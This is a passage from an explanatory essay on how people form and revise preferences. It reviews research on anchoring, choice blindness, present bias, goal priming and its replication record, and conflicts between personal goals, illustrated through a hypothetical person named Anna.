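Two meta-analyses help explain why. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results of all kinds and found a large overall effect, but the effect was smaller or absent when the numbers were random or participants had incentives. *Anchoring in economics*, on which Maniadis also worked, pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect. This effect was smaller than in the early studies and weaker for random numbers, but incentives made no clear difference. A random number can probably change what people will pay, but seldom enough to triple it.

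### Defending a choice nobody made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to study what people say about their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked participants why they had chosen it. Three times per participant, he used a hidden duplicate to hand over the photograph they had rejected instead.

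Participants noticed 46 of the 354 analysable switches (13 per cent) at the time. The total rises to at most 26 per cent if it includes every switch they later claimed to have noticed. They were no more likely to notice a switch when the two faces looked quite different. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a trick.

Most of them then explained the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. A few instead mentioned a feature that only the face they had chosen had, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph in front of them wasn't smiling.

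Johansson and Hall named the effect choice blindness. Their team ran three earlier experiments with faces or abstract patterns on a screen, each with 18 to 22 people. Participants noticed between 19 and 37 per cent of the switches. Hall (2010) reports similar results for the taste of jam and the smell of tea. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* describes the wider finding as robust to checks on attention and engagement. But much of this work comes from the same group of researchers.

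The experiment is better evidence that weak preferences are easy to replace than that participants had no preference when they chose. Chater's supporters can say that participants made up a preference for the wrong face as easily as they would have made one up for the right face. But someone can prefer one face slightly and forget which one a few seconds later, and the misplaced compliments about a smile suggest that some people did remember something of their first reaction. People can also have a preference without being able to report the causes of their choice.

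### Whether experience reveals a preference

Preference reversals were a particular problem for economists, whose theories usually assume that people choose what they most prefer. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 possible faults in the psychologists' experiments and designed new experiments to avoid them, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes or let participants trade the bets with one another, and still found reversals.

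Slovic reports that Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994 finally eliminated preference reversals. They used markets in which people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Plott later proposed that people have preferences but must discover them. On his hypothesis, people answer impulsively when a task is new, and practice and feedback gradually bring their answers into line with the preferences they already had.

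The economist John List gave each of a group of sports card traders one of two collectable items of similar value, then offered to exchange it for the other. Inexperienced traders mostly kept the item they were given, which suggests that owning it made it seem better. Dealers were much more willing to swap. But the experiment only tested the effect of ownership, so it doesn't show that dealers would ignore an irrelevant number or avoid preference reversals with unfamiliar bets.

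Consistency after practice is also compatible with the view that people construct their preferences. If Anna loses money in a market whenever her prices and choices disagree, she will learn to make them agree, but she could do so by changing either one. To show that she had discovered a preference she already had, researchers would need to start people off with different answers and see whether practice led them to the same one.

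Ariely and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 53 students, who bid in groups for the chance to earn money by listening to the unpleasant sound. Some groups had first considered an offer of 10 cents and others an offer of a dollar. Over nine rounds, the market brought bids within each group closer together, but the 10-cent and dollar groups showed no sign of converging. Plott could fairly reply that nine rounds in 25 minutes is very little experience.

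His hypothesis is therefore most convincing for decisions that people repeat often and whose results they soon see, such as buying groceries. It explains why reversals disappear in some markets, but it explains the anchored prices in Ariely's experiments much less well and doesn't address choice blindness.

### Preferences that exist before anyone asks

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson helped to develop the constructive view, but he later argued that other researchers had taken it too far. He thinks people also have inherent preferences, which exist before anyone elicits them and may lie dormant until a person encounters the right object. For example, Anna might be unable to say how firm a mattress she wants, and a shop assistant could easily talk her into "medium". After a night on it, she will know whether she likes it, and the label will have little effect on her opinion.

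This reply fits the rankings of annoyances, which the anchors didn't visibly change. It also explains why nearly everyone preferred the keyboard to the trackball. Simonson can grant that people invent prices and settle many close choices on the spot, because a disposition to enjoy something needn't include an exact measure of that enjoyment. The studies in *Tom Sawyer* are harder for him to explain, because their participants had already sampled the experience.

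His reply also makes inherent preferences hard to use in advance. If Anna can tell whether she likes a mattress only after sleeping on it, her friend can't find out by asking her in the shop. He could guess from what she has liked before, or arrange a trial. When neither is possible, he may know that she has a preference without knowing what it is.

### Fixed values with random errors

Another reply is that people's values stay the same, but their answers vary because they misjudge those values. Suppose the cake is worth 6 to Anna and the apple 5, and that each time she considers them she makes separate random errors in judging the two values. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, she will choose the apple about 24 per cent of the time. A friend who asked her four times might conclude that she had changed her mind, even though the cake was always worth more to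 her. Such errors could explain much of the ordinary inconsistency in people's answers, perhaps including some of the instability in repeated moral choices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this explanation, in which each student truly prefers one bet in a pair but sometimes reports the wrong one by mistake when choosing or pricing. Such mistakes should produce reversals in both directions. In the first experiment, students chose the likely bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1 per cent. Mistakes could produce these unequal numbers if most students truly preferred the same bet and made more mistakes in one task than in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore calculated what share of students would have to truly prefer the likely bet, and found that no possible share fitted the data in any of their three experiments.

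A more complicated version of the random-error explanation does better. The likely bet pays at most $4, so it can't reasonably be worth more than that, and mistakes in pricing it will mostly make the price too low. The long shot pays up to $16, so mistakes can make its price much too high. Random errors could therefore raise the price of the long shot and lower the price of the likely bet, even if the person's true values never changed.

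But the same limit applies when the prize is a dinner, since a chance of a dinner can't be worth more than the dinner. So this version doesn't explain why reversals became so much rarer with such prizes. Errors may explain some of the 24 per cent that remained, and the use of dollars for both prize and price probably explains much of the rest.

Random errors can't explain why people with high social security numbers would pay more, because such errors wouldn't depend on the number. Defenders of fixed values could say that people are unsure of their own values and treat the number as a hint. Ariely and colleagues tested this by giving 44 students three hypothetical offers of payment, each for listening to a different sound. Some students received offers of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others received them in reverse order. By the third sound everyone had seen the same offers, so people treating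 them as hints should have ended up with similar prices. Instead, those who started at 90 cents wanted 63 cents on average, and those who started at 10 cents wanted 45.

### From bets and faces to having children

These experiments are a poor guide to Anna's most important goals because people in them chose between nearly equal options, where a small influence can decide the choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets that were worth about the same, and Johansson and colleagues roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness. A method of asking that changes which of two $4 bets Anna prefers won't necessarily change whether she wants children.

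Wording also affected a weightier choice, the one between treatments for lung cancer. But the respondents in that experiment made a hypothetical decision in a few minutes, whereas people usually think about having children for years and discuss it with their partner.

Long-running studies also suggest that the wish for children exists before people are asked about it. The Berkeley students' ratings of family goals at 18 helped predict their ratings at 40, and among the childless adults in Buchinger's study, an early wish for children predicted worse mental health in midlife. A wish made up for a survey would be unlikely to predict how people felt decades later.

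Slovic could accept these findings, because people may construct a preference once and then keep it. At 15, Anna might have told an aunt that she wanted two children only because her best friend had said the same. If she repeated it, planned around it and chose a partner who agreed, it would be a real goal by the time she was 30. Ariely and colleagues describe a similar effect on a small scale, in which a first price becomes a precedent for later ones. A correlation over 22 years shows that a wish lasted, but not that it existed before someone first asked about it.

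The constructive view is probably right about many of the details. Anna can be sure that she wants children and have no idea how much of her career she would give up to have a third. Like the students who knew that the sound was worse than spoiled milk but not what it was worth in dollars, she may be able to rank her goals without knowing how much of one she would trade for another. She also can't learn this in the way Plott describes, because she can't repeat the decision and compare the results.

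Asking Anna about such a trade-off may therefore influence what she wants. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry about this in medicine, where doctors are supposed to inform a patient and then respect her decision. If the patient forms her preference while the doctor is explaining the options, he can't avoid helping to shape it, and MacLean thinks he should do so consciously and without dominating her. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic similarly recommend that researchers who run environmental surveys work as architects rather than archaeologists, breaking a difficult question into parts and helping people build an answer they can defend. Anna's friend could do the same by asking about the third child in several ways and showing her where her answers disagree. Even after such a conversation, two of the 11 students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about their reversals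 refused to change their answers and insisted that both were what they really felt.

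## Whether a new situation changes what people want

Anna plans to swim after work on Thursday. That afternoon her colleagues invite her to the pub, and she goes. Her behaviour changed with the situation, and there are at least three possible explanations. She may have stopped caring about fitness, which would be a change in her goals. She may have wanted both fitness and company all along, and the invitation gave her an opportunity she didn't have that morning. Or she may still want to be fit but not have thought about it, because the invitation drew her attention to another goal she already had.

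A friend acting on Anna's behalf would do something different in each case. If she no longer cares about fitness, he could cancel her pool membership. If she is balancing the same goals as before, he should tell her what is available and leave her alone. If she has only forgotten about swimming, he should remind her.

The four views of what people want lead to different expectations about the invitation. If lasting aims lie beneath changing wants, the pub has changed only how Anna pursues her aims that evening, and she should still care about her health on Friday. If her goals vary with the situation in an if-then pattern, the next invitation should have the same effect as this one. If she has two sets of motives, a cue should affect her most when it matches a strong implicit motive, and a laughing group at her door should sway her more than an email. If people form preferences when they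 have to choose, the invitation may have created a wish for company that didn't exist at lunchtime, and its wording should affect her choice.

Psychologists and economists have tested such expectations by changing people's bodily state, the delay before they get something, or the cues around them.

### Snacks for next week

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, either fruit (an apple or a banana) or something unhealthy such as crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar. Each person chose a snack to be delivered in a week, knowing whether it would arrive just after lunch or late in the afternoon. The experimenters varied the time of day when people chose, so some were hungry and others had just eaten. A week later the experimenters came back, claimed to have no record of what anyone had picked,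 and let everyone choose again.

There were 50 people in each group. The last column of the table follows from the numbers who switched in each direction.

| State when choosing in advance | Expected state at delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Switched, of those who had chosen fruit | Chose an unhealthy snack on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% | 92% |
| Just eaten | Hungry | 56% | 82% | 88% |
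| Hungry | Just eaten | 44% | 69% | 82% |
| Just eaten | Just eaten | 26% | 62% | 70% |

People who expected to be hungry at delivery were 32 percentage points more likely, on average, to order something unhealthy. Their goals need not have changed, because a hungry person benefits more from a chocolate bar than someone who has just had lunch does. A person with fixed goals could sensibly order a chocolate bar for the late afternoon and an apple for after lunch.

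But people who were hungry when they ordered were also 20 percentage points more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, and this is harder to justify. Next week's chocolate bar will satisfy next week's hunger equally well whether or not Anna is hungry today, so new opportunities can't explain the effect.

Read and van Leeuwen adopt an explanation from the economist George Loewenstein. We predict what we will want by starting from what we want now and adjusting for the change in circumstances. We adjust too little when the change involves a bodily or emotional state such as hunger, fear or sexual arousal, because it is very hard to imagine a state we aren't in. Loewenstein compares this to the difficulty of understanding another person's feelings and calls it an empathy gap within one person. In one of his experiments, participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those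 who chose before attempting the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had tried the questions and become curious.

On Loewenstein's account, Anna's goal for next week can stay the same while her belief about how to achieve it is wrong. She wants a snack that will suit her then, but she misjudges which one will. Alternatively, hunger might have made people think about food and forget about their health. Read and van Leeuwen recorded only choices, so their results fit either explanation. They also used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger, but people may be more tired as well as hungrier at half past four.

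Misprediction is a poor explanation for what happened on the day. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about five of the 101 who had ordered something unhealthy switched to fruit. Even in the group that was hungry on both occasions, 9 of the 11 who had ordered fruit changed their minds. These people could have predicted what they would want from what they already wanted. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, because they expect their future selves to exercise self-control that they won't exercise now.

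Hunger also seems to affect choices that have nothing to do with food. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (2019) compared choices after a ten-hour fast with choices within two hours of a meal. A typical question was whether participants would rather have five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours, according to the Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you’re hungry*. Hungry participants were less willing to wait, both for food and for rewards that couldn't relieve their hunger. If hunger only made food more useful, it should have affected only the choices about food. But results for money are less consistent across studies.

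### A hundred now or 120 in a month

Present bias is economists' term for the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Suppose Anna counts every later reward at 0.7 of its value, however long the wait. Offered £100 now or £120 in a month, she compares 100 with 0.7 × 120 = 84 and takes the £100. If the choice is between £100 in a year and £120 in a year and a month, both rewards are later, so she compares 70 with 84 and prefers to wait for the £120. Once the year has passed, she will change her mind and prefer the £100, although the amounts are the same and she has learned nothing new.

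Impatience alone doesn't produce this reversal. If Anna instead reduced the value of a reward by a fifth for each month of waiting, £120 in a month would be worth 96 to her, and she would take the £100. Viewed from a year ahead, the £100 would be worth about 6.9 and the £120 about 6.6, so she would still prefer the £100. Ainslie notes in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing* that standard economic theory assumes this steady discounting, although observers since Plato have noticed that people tend to act against what they consider their own interests.

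A common formula combines the two patterns:

value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit in the present period, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the benefits in later periods. The parameter δ represents steady impatience, and β is the extra reduction for every benefit that isn't immediate. In Anna's first example, β is 0.7 and δ is 1.

The formula also explains reversals between two things that arrive together, like the snacks. In an example adapted from Read and van Leeuwen, fruit gives Anna 25 units of benefit while she eats it and 200 later, and chocolate gives her 100 both times. When both are in front of her, fruit is worth 25 + 0.7 × 200 = 165 and chocolate is worth 100 + 0.7 × 100 = 170, so she takes the chocolate. A week earlier, all the benefits are in the future, so they are all multiplied by 0.7. Fruit is then worth 0.7 × 225 = 157.5 and chocolate 0.7 × 200 = 140,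 so she prefers the fruit.

Both calculations use the same values for how much Anna enjoys chocolate and how much good the fruit does her. In this sense her goals are fixed, and only their relative weight changes as the moment approaches. But the formula doesn't explain why β is less than 1. Perhaps nearby pleasures capture her attention, or perhaps she really cares less about her future when she has to give something up for it.

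Choices about money are a poor measure of present bias, because someone who receives £100 today needn't spend it today. In *Working over Time* (2013), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger therefore asked people to divide unpleasant work between dates and later let them divide it again. Participants showed considerably more present bias about the work than in a companion study with money, where choices were almost consistent over time. Most later studies also find present bias on average, and less of it when the rewards are money.

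Some people might choose to do less work on the day because they are unexpectedly tired or busy, but this can't fully explain a shift in one direction, since others would have more energy than they expected and choose to do more. The shift needs another cause, such as present bias or a general tendency to underestimate how tedious the work will be. Some evidence suggests that people foresee the problem. Participants with more present bias were more likely to want a commitment device, which would make their earlier decision binding. Someone who had failed to predict how she would feel would have no reason to want one.

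Experiments may have underestimated present bias. Researchers often ask participants to make many decisions and then carry out only one, chosen at random, so a participant who decides to work now may not have to. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before work started. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain. This is a working paper, and other researchers have not yet confirmed the result.

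### Words that were supposed to activate a goal

Anna knows that she is hungry and that the cake is in front of her. Psychologists have claimed that things she hardly notices can also determine which goal she pursues. *Priming Behavior* (Dai et al., 2023) traces the idea to William James, who suggested in 1890 that thinking of an action can be enough to set it off. In 1996, John Bargh and his colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after rearranging sentences that contained words about old age. Psychologists call cues like these words primes.

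In 2001, Bargh and colleagues applied the idea to goals. Participants read either achievement words, such as "strive" and "attain", or neutral words, and then did a demanding mental task. Those who had read the achievement words did better. According to Engeser and Baumann (2014), Bargh explained that people had met such words before when they were trying to do well, so reading them brought back that goal. The effect was also larger after a five-minute delay. This seemed to suggest that the words had activated a goal and not just left a memory, since a memory should fade while an unmet goal should persist.

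If Bargh was right, attention can move between goals without the person knowing. Anna might work harder on a report because she had walked past a poster with the word "win" on it, and be unable to explain why. What she was trying to do at any moment would depend on details that neither she nor her friend could track.

The experiment has not replicated well. Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated it twice (*Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*). In the first attempt, with 98 participants, the average scores differed in the opposite direction from Bargh's. The second tested the effect of the five-minute delay and also failed to replicate the result. Engeser and Baumann cite three other studies as successful replications, but FORRT's *The automated will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the failure. Part of the disagreement is about how closely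 a study has to copy the original to count as a replication.

The evidence on old age and walking had a similar history. *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, counts 15 tests of the effect by 2012. Researchers who didn't reproduce the effect often reported finding the conditions under which it occurs, so their failures looked like progress in understanding it.

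Two large meta-analyses nevertheless found that priming affects behaviour. In 2016, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues combined 352 results from 133 studies that primed people with words connected with an action or a goal. The average effect was about 0.35 standard deviations. If we picked at random one person who had read the words and one who hadn't, the first would show more of the expected behaviour about 60 per cent of the time. The effect was larger when people valued the primed goal and seemed to shrink after they had a chance to satisfy it, as we would expect if the words activated goals.

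Dai and colleagues then combined 351 studies with a wider range of primes, including money and religion, and found an average effect of 0.37. The table shows how the estimate varies with the studies included and the method of correcting for publication bias, which arises when successful experiments are more likely to be published.

| Estimate | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All studies, without correction | 0.37 |
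| Published studies only | 0.39 |
| Unpublished studies only | 0.26 |
| Corrected for larger effects in small studies | 0.29 |
| Assuming that journals strongly favour significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Assuming that journals strongly favour significant results in the expected direction | 0.03 |

Dai and colleagues consider the assumption behind the 0.27 more suitable than the one behind the 0.03, because their data include effects in both directions. Another method still gave 0.14 under extreme publication bias, and they conclude that priming is real. But researchers who expect achievement words to improve performance are surely keener to publish an improvement than a decline, so the bias probably favours one direction more than the assumption behind the 0.27 allows. Only three of the 224 reports covered preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a plan before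 seeing the data. These studies showed no effect on average. Three reports are too few to settle the matter, as Dai and colleagues point out, but preregistration leaves researchers the least room to choose a favourable analysis.

The effects also vary a great deal around the average. The variances that Dai and colleagues report imply that the true effect in a new experiment would probably be between −0.4 and 1.15. So even if we accept the average of 0.37, we could hardly predict what a particular prime would do. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) makes this objection among many others, and adds that 84 per cent of the effects came from primes that participants could see. People may have noticed those cues and responded to them deliberately, which nobody disputes they can do.

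Close replications avoid much of the problem of publication bias. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collects 70 of them, covering 49 findings about how primes affect thoughts, attitudes and behaviour.

| Who ran the replication | Number | Significant in the original direction | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with at least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
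| Independent teams | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

The confidence interval for the independent teams runs from −0.03 to 0.03. Defenders of priming argue that it is very sensitive to context, so the original researchers may know how to produce it and others may not. But if nobody can name the necessary conditions, we have no reason to expect the effect outside those researchers' laboratories. Mac Giolla and colleagues conclude that defenders now have the burden of proof.

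The same split appears in workplace research, where the management scholar Gary Latham and his colleagues have used a photograph of a runner winning a race to make employees work harder. Their paper *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal* (2023), a reply to critics who had found signs of publication bias, reported an average effect of 0.67 from 11 field experiments with 534 people. Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (2026) reanalysed their wider set of 69 results. Latham and his collaborators had obtained significant effects 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for other researchers.

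Schimmack also combined four experiments in which Latham and a colleague had tested primes with and without giving people feedback on their performance. Without feedback, the average effect was 0.13 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.36). When Schimmack asked about unpublished failures, Latham said that he had none and that his studies probably worked because he ran pilot studies first. Careful piloting could explain some of his success, but not why the picture had so little effect without feedback. Schimmack's posts haven't been peer reviewed, though anyone can check his calculations against the published data.

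Defenders of priming can still argue that primes affect people differently. The word "win" might make Anna work harder and make Ben anxious, as we would expect from Mischel and Shoda's theory, and the two effects would cancel out in an average. Replication Index's *Individual Differences Do Not Salvage The Priming Train Wreck* (2026) accepts that such effects are possible. But differences between people can only explain why a real effect varies; they aren't evidence that the effect exists. To show that it does, researchers would have to test the same people many times and find that each person responds consistently.

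The best estimate is that unnoticed words and pictures have almost no effect on average, though they may have small effects in conditions that nobody has yet identified. The evidence that hunger and delay affect choices is much stronger. In the Amsterdam experiment, the proportion of people choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 51 per cent a week ahead to 83 per cent on the day, and current hunger changed advance orders by about 20 percentage points. Those figures come from one study of cheap snacks and may not apply to larger decisions, but the experiments on work confirm that delay matters. Anna's friend should therefore consider whether she has eaten and how soon she will have to live with her choice, but he can probably ignore the posters in her office.

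### Which preference is Anna's own

Suppose Anna orders fruit on Monday and takes chocolate on Friday. The experiments show that preferences reverse like this, but they don't establish which food she really wanted, because the results would look the same either way. Many economists describe present bias as a departure from the person's true interests, which assumes that Anna really wanted the fruit and gave in to temptation.

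Monday's choice has some advantages. Anna can compare the two snacks without either being within reach, and she may have preferred fruit on every other day of the week. If she pays for a commitment device, she evidently wants Monday's choice to prevail. But she also makes that commitment on Monday, so it can't be independent evidence that Monday's choice is right. It shows that, while she still preferred fruit, she expected to change her mind and tried to hold herself to her first choice.

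Friday's choice has advantages too. On Monday, Anna can order an apple and enjoy thinking of herself as a healthy eater without yet having to give up the chocolate. On Friday, choosing the apple means giving up the chocolate, and she knows how hungry she is. Similarly, a woman might write in her birth plan that she wants no pain relief, then ask for it during labour. Few people would insist that her earlier preference was the real one, because she has since learned what the pain is like. But if a man who has stopped drinking asks a friend for whisky at midnight, many of us would side with his earlier preference not to drink, even though his craving is as vivid to him as her pain is to her.

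We treat these cases differently because we have views about health, pain and addiction, and about what each person would say afterwards. Later approval is useful evidence, but it also depends on the situation the person is in. On Saturday, when Anna is no longer hungry and has already enjoyed the chocolate, she may regret eating it too easily. A reversal, like an if-then profile, doesn't show which situation she thinks is better for deciding, so her friend must apply his own standard unless he can find that out.

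### An experiment to separate the explanations

When hunger changes what people choose, it may have changed their goals, their attention or only what the options can do for them. Most experiments compare choices in two situations, and the choices could differ under any of these explanations. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to measure the trade-offs people make between their goals.

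In *Hunger induced changes in food choice* (2010), hungry and sated participants chose between pairs of snacks that varied separately in how much they liked them, how large the portions were and how soon participants could eat them. This design lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters to people, so they can detect changes in what people care about as well as in what they pick.

In a fuller version, participants would list their goals several weeks in advance. They would then choose between snacks on two days, once when hungry and once after a meal, and say how much they expected each snack to relieve their hunger, please them and affect their health. On each day, half of them would first see a reminder of a goal from their own list.

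If Anna's goals are fixed and only her opportunities change, she will expect more relief from a chocolate bar when she is hungry, but she will give up the same amount of health for a given amount of relief whether or not she is hungry. If hunger draws her attention away from her health, this trade-off will differ when she is hungry, and reading the reminder in her own words, "lose five kilos", will bring it back to normal. If hunger changes the goal itself, the trade-off will still differ after she reads the reminder. Testing her again after dinner would show whether the change lasts.

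The reminder might also create a preference instead of reminding people of one they already have. To check, experimenters should show some participants a goal from a stranger's list. If a stranger's goal, such as "run a marathon", affects Anna's choices as much as her own does, the experimenters have given her a new preference. If no reminder has any effect, they should ask her what she was thinking about as she chose, because people can read a reminder of a goal without thinking about the goal.

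## Whether conflicting goals settle into one ranking

The proposed experiment would measure how much health Anna would give up for a given amount of relief from hunger. If she traded off every pair of goals at a steady rate, and those rates were consistent with one another, her goals would form a single ranking however often they conflicted. A friend could then work out what she wanted even when she felt torn.

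The four views differ on how likely conflicting goals are to settle into one ranking. If Anna has lasting aims beneath her changing wants, she should be able to settle a conflict between two lesser goals by asking which better serves the lasting aim. If her goals vary with the situation, she may put one goal first at work and another at home. If she has two sets of motives, any ranking she describes may leave one set out. And if Slovic is right, she may decide how much one goal is worth relative to another only when she has to choose.

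### Conflicts that pass and conflicts that last

Lewin pictured wants as forces and sorted conflicts by whether things attract or repel. Anna has an approach-approach conflict when she must choose between two holidays she would love, and an avoidance-avoidance conflict when she must either spend tonight on her tax return or pay a fine. In an approach-avoidance conflict, the same thing attracts and repels her, as when she wants to talk to her father about his drinking but dreads the conversation. The American psychologist Neal Miller, who studied such conflicts in rats, also discussed double approach-avoidance, in which each of two options has both good and bad features. Many important decisions are like this, such as choosing between two jobs when one pays more but has longer hours.

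Miller trained hungry rats to run down an alley to food, then gave them an electric shock while they ate. When he put them back at the start, they ran part of the way and stopped. He proposed that the attraction of the food and the fear of the shock both grow as the rat gets closer, but that the fear grows faster. The rat sets out because the attraction is stronger far from the food, and it stops where the fear has grown to equal the attraction. Similarly, Anna may be determined in January to speak to her father in March, then lose her nerve at his door. Present bias usually favors the pleasant option more as the moment approaches, whereas here the fear gains on the attraction.

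The same reasoning implies that most approach-approach conflicts end quickly. Once Anna starts reading about one of the holidays, it attracts her more than the other. So brief hesitation between two good options is poor evidence either that she has no ranking or that she had one all along. An approach-avoidance conflict can last much longer, because each step toward the goal gives her a stronger reason to retreat.

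### Rating goals against one another

In 1988 Robert Emmons and Laura King introduced a way to measure conflict among all the goals a person is pursuing. As *Aiming at a Moving Target* describes it, participants list their goals along both the rows and the columns of a table, then rate how reaching each goal would affect each of the others. A positive number means it would help, a negative number means it would get in the way, and zero means it would do neither. The sum of the ratings measures the person's overall level of conflict.

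| Effect of succeeding at this goal | On losing five kilos | On getting promoted | On seeing friends more | On saving for a flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing five kilos | | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Getting promoted | −1 | | −2 | +2 |
| Seeing friends more | −1 | 0 | | −1 |
| Saving for a flat | +1 | 0 | −1 | |

The effects needn't be mutual. Anna, for example, thinks a promotion would badly hurt her social life, but that seeing her friends wouldn't hurt her chances of promotion. Her ratings add up to −3, with −7 for interference and +4 for help. Ben's total would also be −3 if he gave three ratings of −1 and rated everything else zero, even though his goals would interfere with one another much less and wouldn't help one another at all.

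In 2004 Michaela Riediger and Alexandra Freund therefore asked about interference and facilitation separately. They found that the two are largely independent, so people whose goals often clash may also have goals that often help each other. Interference was associated with lower well-being, and facilitation with more persistent pursuit of the goals. *Study protocol for an adapted personal project analysis* likewise uses separate scales for conflict and facilitation, each from 0 to 5. Participants also rate their everyday goals against ten personal values, which can reveal a goal that fits well with a person's other goals but badly with what she cares about most.

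Ratings of real goals suggest that many pairs hardly affect each other. In *The interaction between dietary and life goals*, participants rated whether their most important life goal made it harder or easier to reach their dietary goals. The average was 4.26, close to the scale's no-effect point. Participants rated regular exercise as making a healthy diet easier (5.5), while being a good parent, saving money and seeing friends averaged between 3.7 and 4.1. The comparison included only about 50 people, and even with an average near the middle, seeing friends may conflict strongly with some individuals' diets.

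Emmons and King found that students' ratings of how much their goals conflicted were fairly stable over a year. If people soon settled such conflicts by ranking their goals, the conflicts should have faded. When Emmons and King sampled students' thoughts and activities during the day, students spent more time thinking about goals that conflicted with others but were less likely to act on them. Stable ratings are also compatible with a settled ranking, though. Anna may have decided long ago that her career comes first and still think, correctly, that she loses friends because of it.

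In Emmons and King's study, students with more conflict between their goals also had more symptoms of depression and more physical complaints. A 2017 meta-analysis by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal found that goal conflict goes with more distress and less well-being, though researchers had measured conflict in such different ways that the results were hard to compare. In an earlier review, *Goal conflict and well-being* (2015), Kelly, Mansell and Wood judged the evidence of harm weaker for conflict between goals than for ambivalence, or mixed feelings about a single goal. *Goal Conflict Linked to Psychological Distress*, from Neuroscience News, reports a survey of more than 200 young adults that linked both to anxiety and depression, but neither predicted worse symptoms a month later. Depressed people may also see more conflict among their goals because everything seems harder to them.

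### A week of desires in Würzburg

Tables of goals depend on people's general impressions of their lives. *Everyday Temptations*, by Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, used experience sampling to study conflict closer to when it happens. The participants were 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg. About three-quarters were students, and the average age was 25. For a week, a device signalled them seven times a day. Each time, they reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, how much it conflicted with their other goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

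The participants answered 92 per cent of the signals and reported 7,827 desires. They gave 53.2 per cent of these desires the lowest possible rating for conflict with a goal. Another 14.7 per cent conflicted mildly, 12.4 per cent somewhat, 10.9 per cent quite strongly and 8.8 per cent highly. They tried to resist 42 per cent of their desires. They acted on 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist and about 70 per cent of the rest.

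The strength of a desire was unrelated to how much it conflicted with other goals (a correlation of .0003), and people were no more likely to resist strong desires than weak ones. Even when people tried to resist a desire they called "irresistible", they acted on it only about 26 per cent of the time. So a friend who ranked Anna's desires by how strongly she felt them would often favour one that she was successfully resisting.

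In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) used the same data to compare kinds of desire. The table shows eight of the 14 kinds they list in a supplement.

| Desire | Average strength (0 to 7) | Average conflict (0 to 4) | Resisted | Acted on despite resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 4.18 | 2.11 | 53% | 16% |
| Sleep | 4.54 | 1.69 | 61% | 15% |
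| Media | 3.65 | 1.32 | 23% | 42% |
| Tobacco | 3.54 | 1.28 | 39% | 17% |
| Sex | 4.39 | 1.06 | 59% | 11% |
| Alcohol | 3.40 | 0.92 | 30% | 22% |
| Eating | 4.03 | 0.84 | 44% | 22% |
| Work | 4.05 | 0.64 | 15% | 43% |

Desires for leisure and sleep conflicted most with people's goals, more than desires for tobacco, sex or alcohol did. Desires to eat conflicted less on average, but people resisted them more often than any other kind because there were so many of them (2,203). Of the 7,573 goals that participants named as conflicting with a desire, 29 per cent were about using time well, 28 per cent were about achievement and 23 per cent were about health. Work could be a desire as well as a goal. People sometimes tried to stop themselves working, and failed 43 per cent of the time, so the conflict wasn't always between pleasure and something more respectable.

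Conflict also varied with where people were, averaging 1.58 at work and 0.87 in other people's homes. Participants were less likely to resist a desire when others were already doing what they wanted to do (28 per cent against 38 per cent), though the desire was no stronger and conflicted no more with other goals. This is roughly what the second view predicts. If Anna resists cake alone at her desk but not among colleagues who are eating it, she may be handling the conflict differently rather than wanting the cake more.

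The drop from 70 to 17 per cent doesn't measure willpower precisely, because people can act on a desire only if they have the chance. Milyavskaya, Saunders and Inzlicht (2021), in *Self-control in daily life*, asked 197 mostly young participants about this and found that they had no opportunity to satisfy a third of their 4,462 desires. When they did have an opportunity, they acted on 94 per cent of the desires they didn't resist and 58 per cent of those they resisted at least slightly. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from Würzburg, where participants simply answered yes or no when asked if they had resisted. But some of the apparent success at resisting desires in Würzburg was probably due to a lack of opportunity.

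### Settling a conflict without ranking the goals

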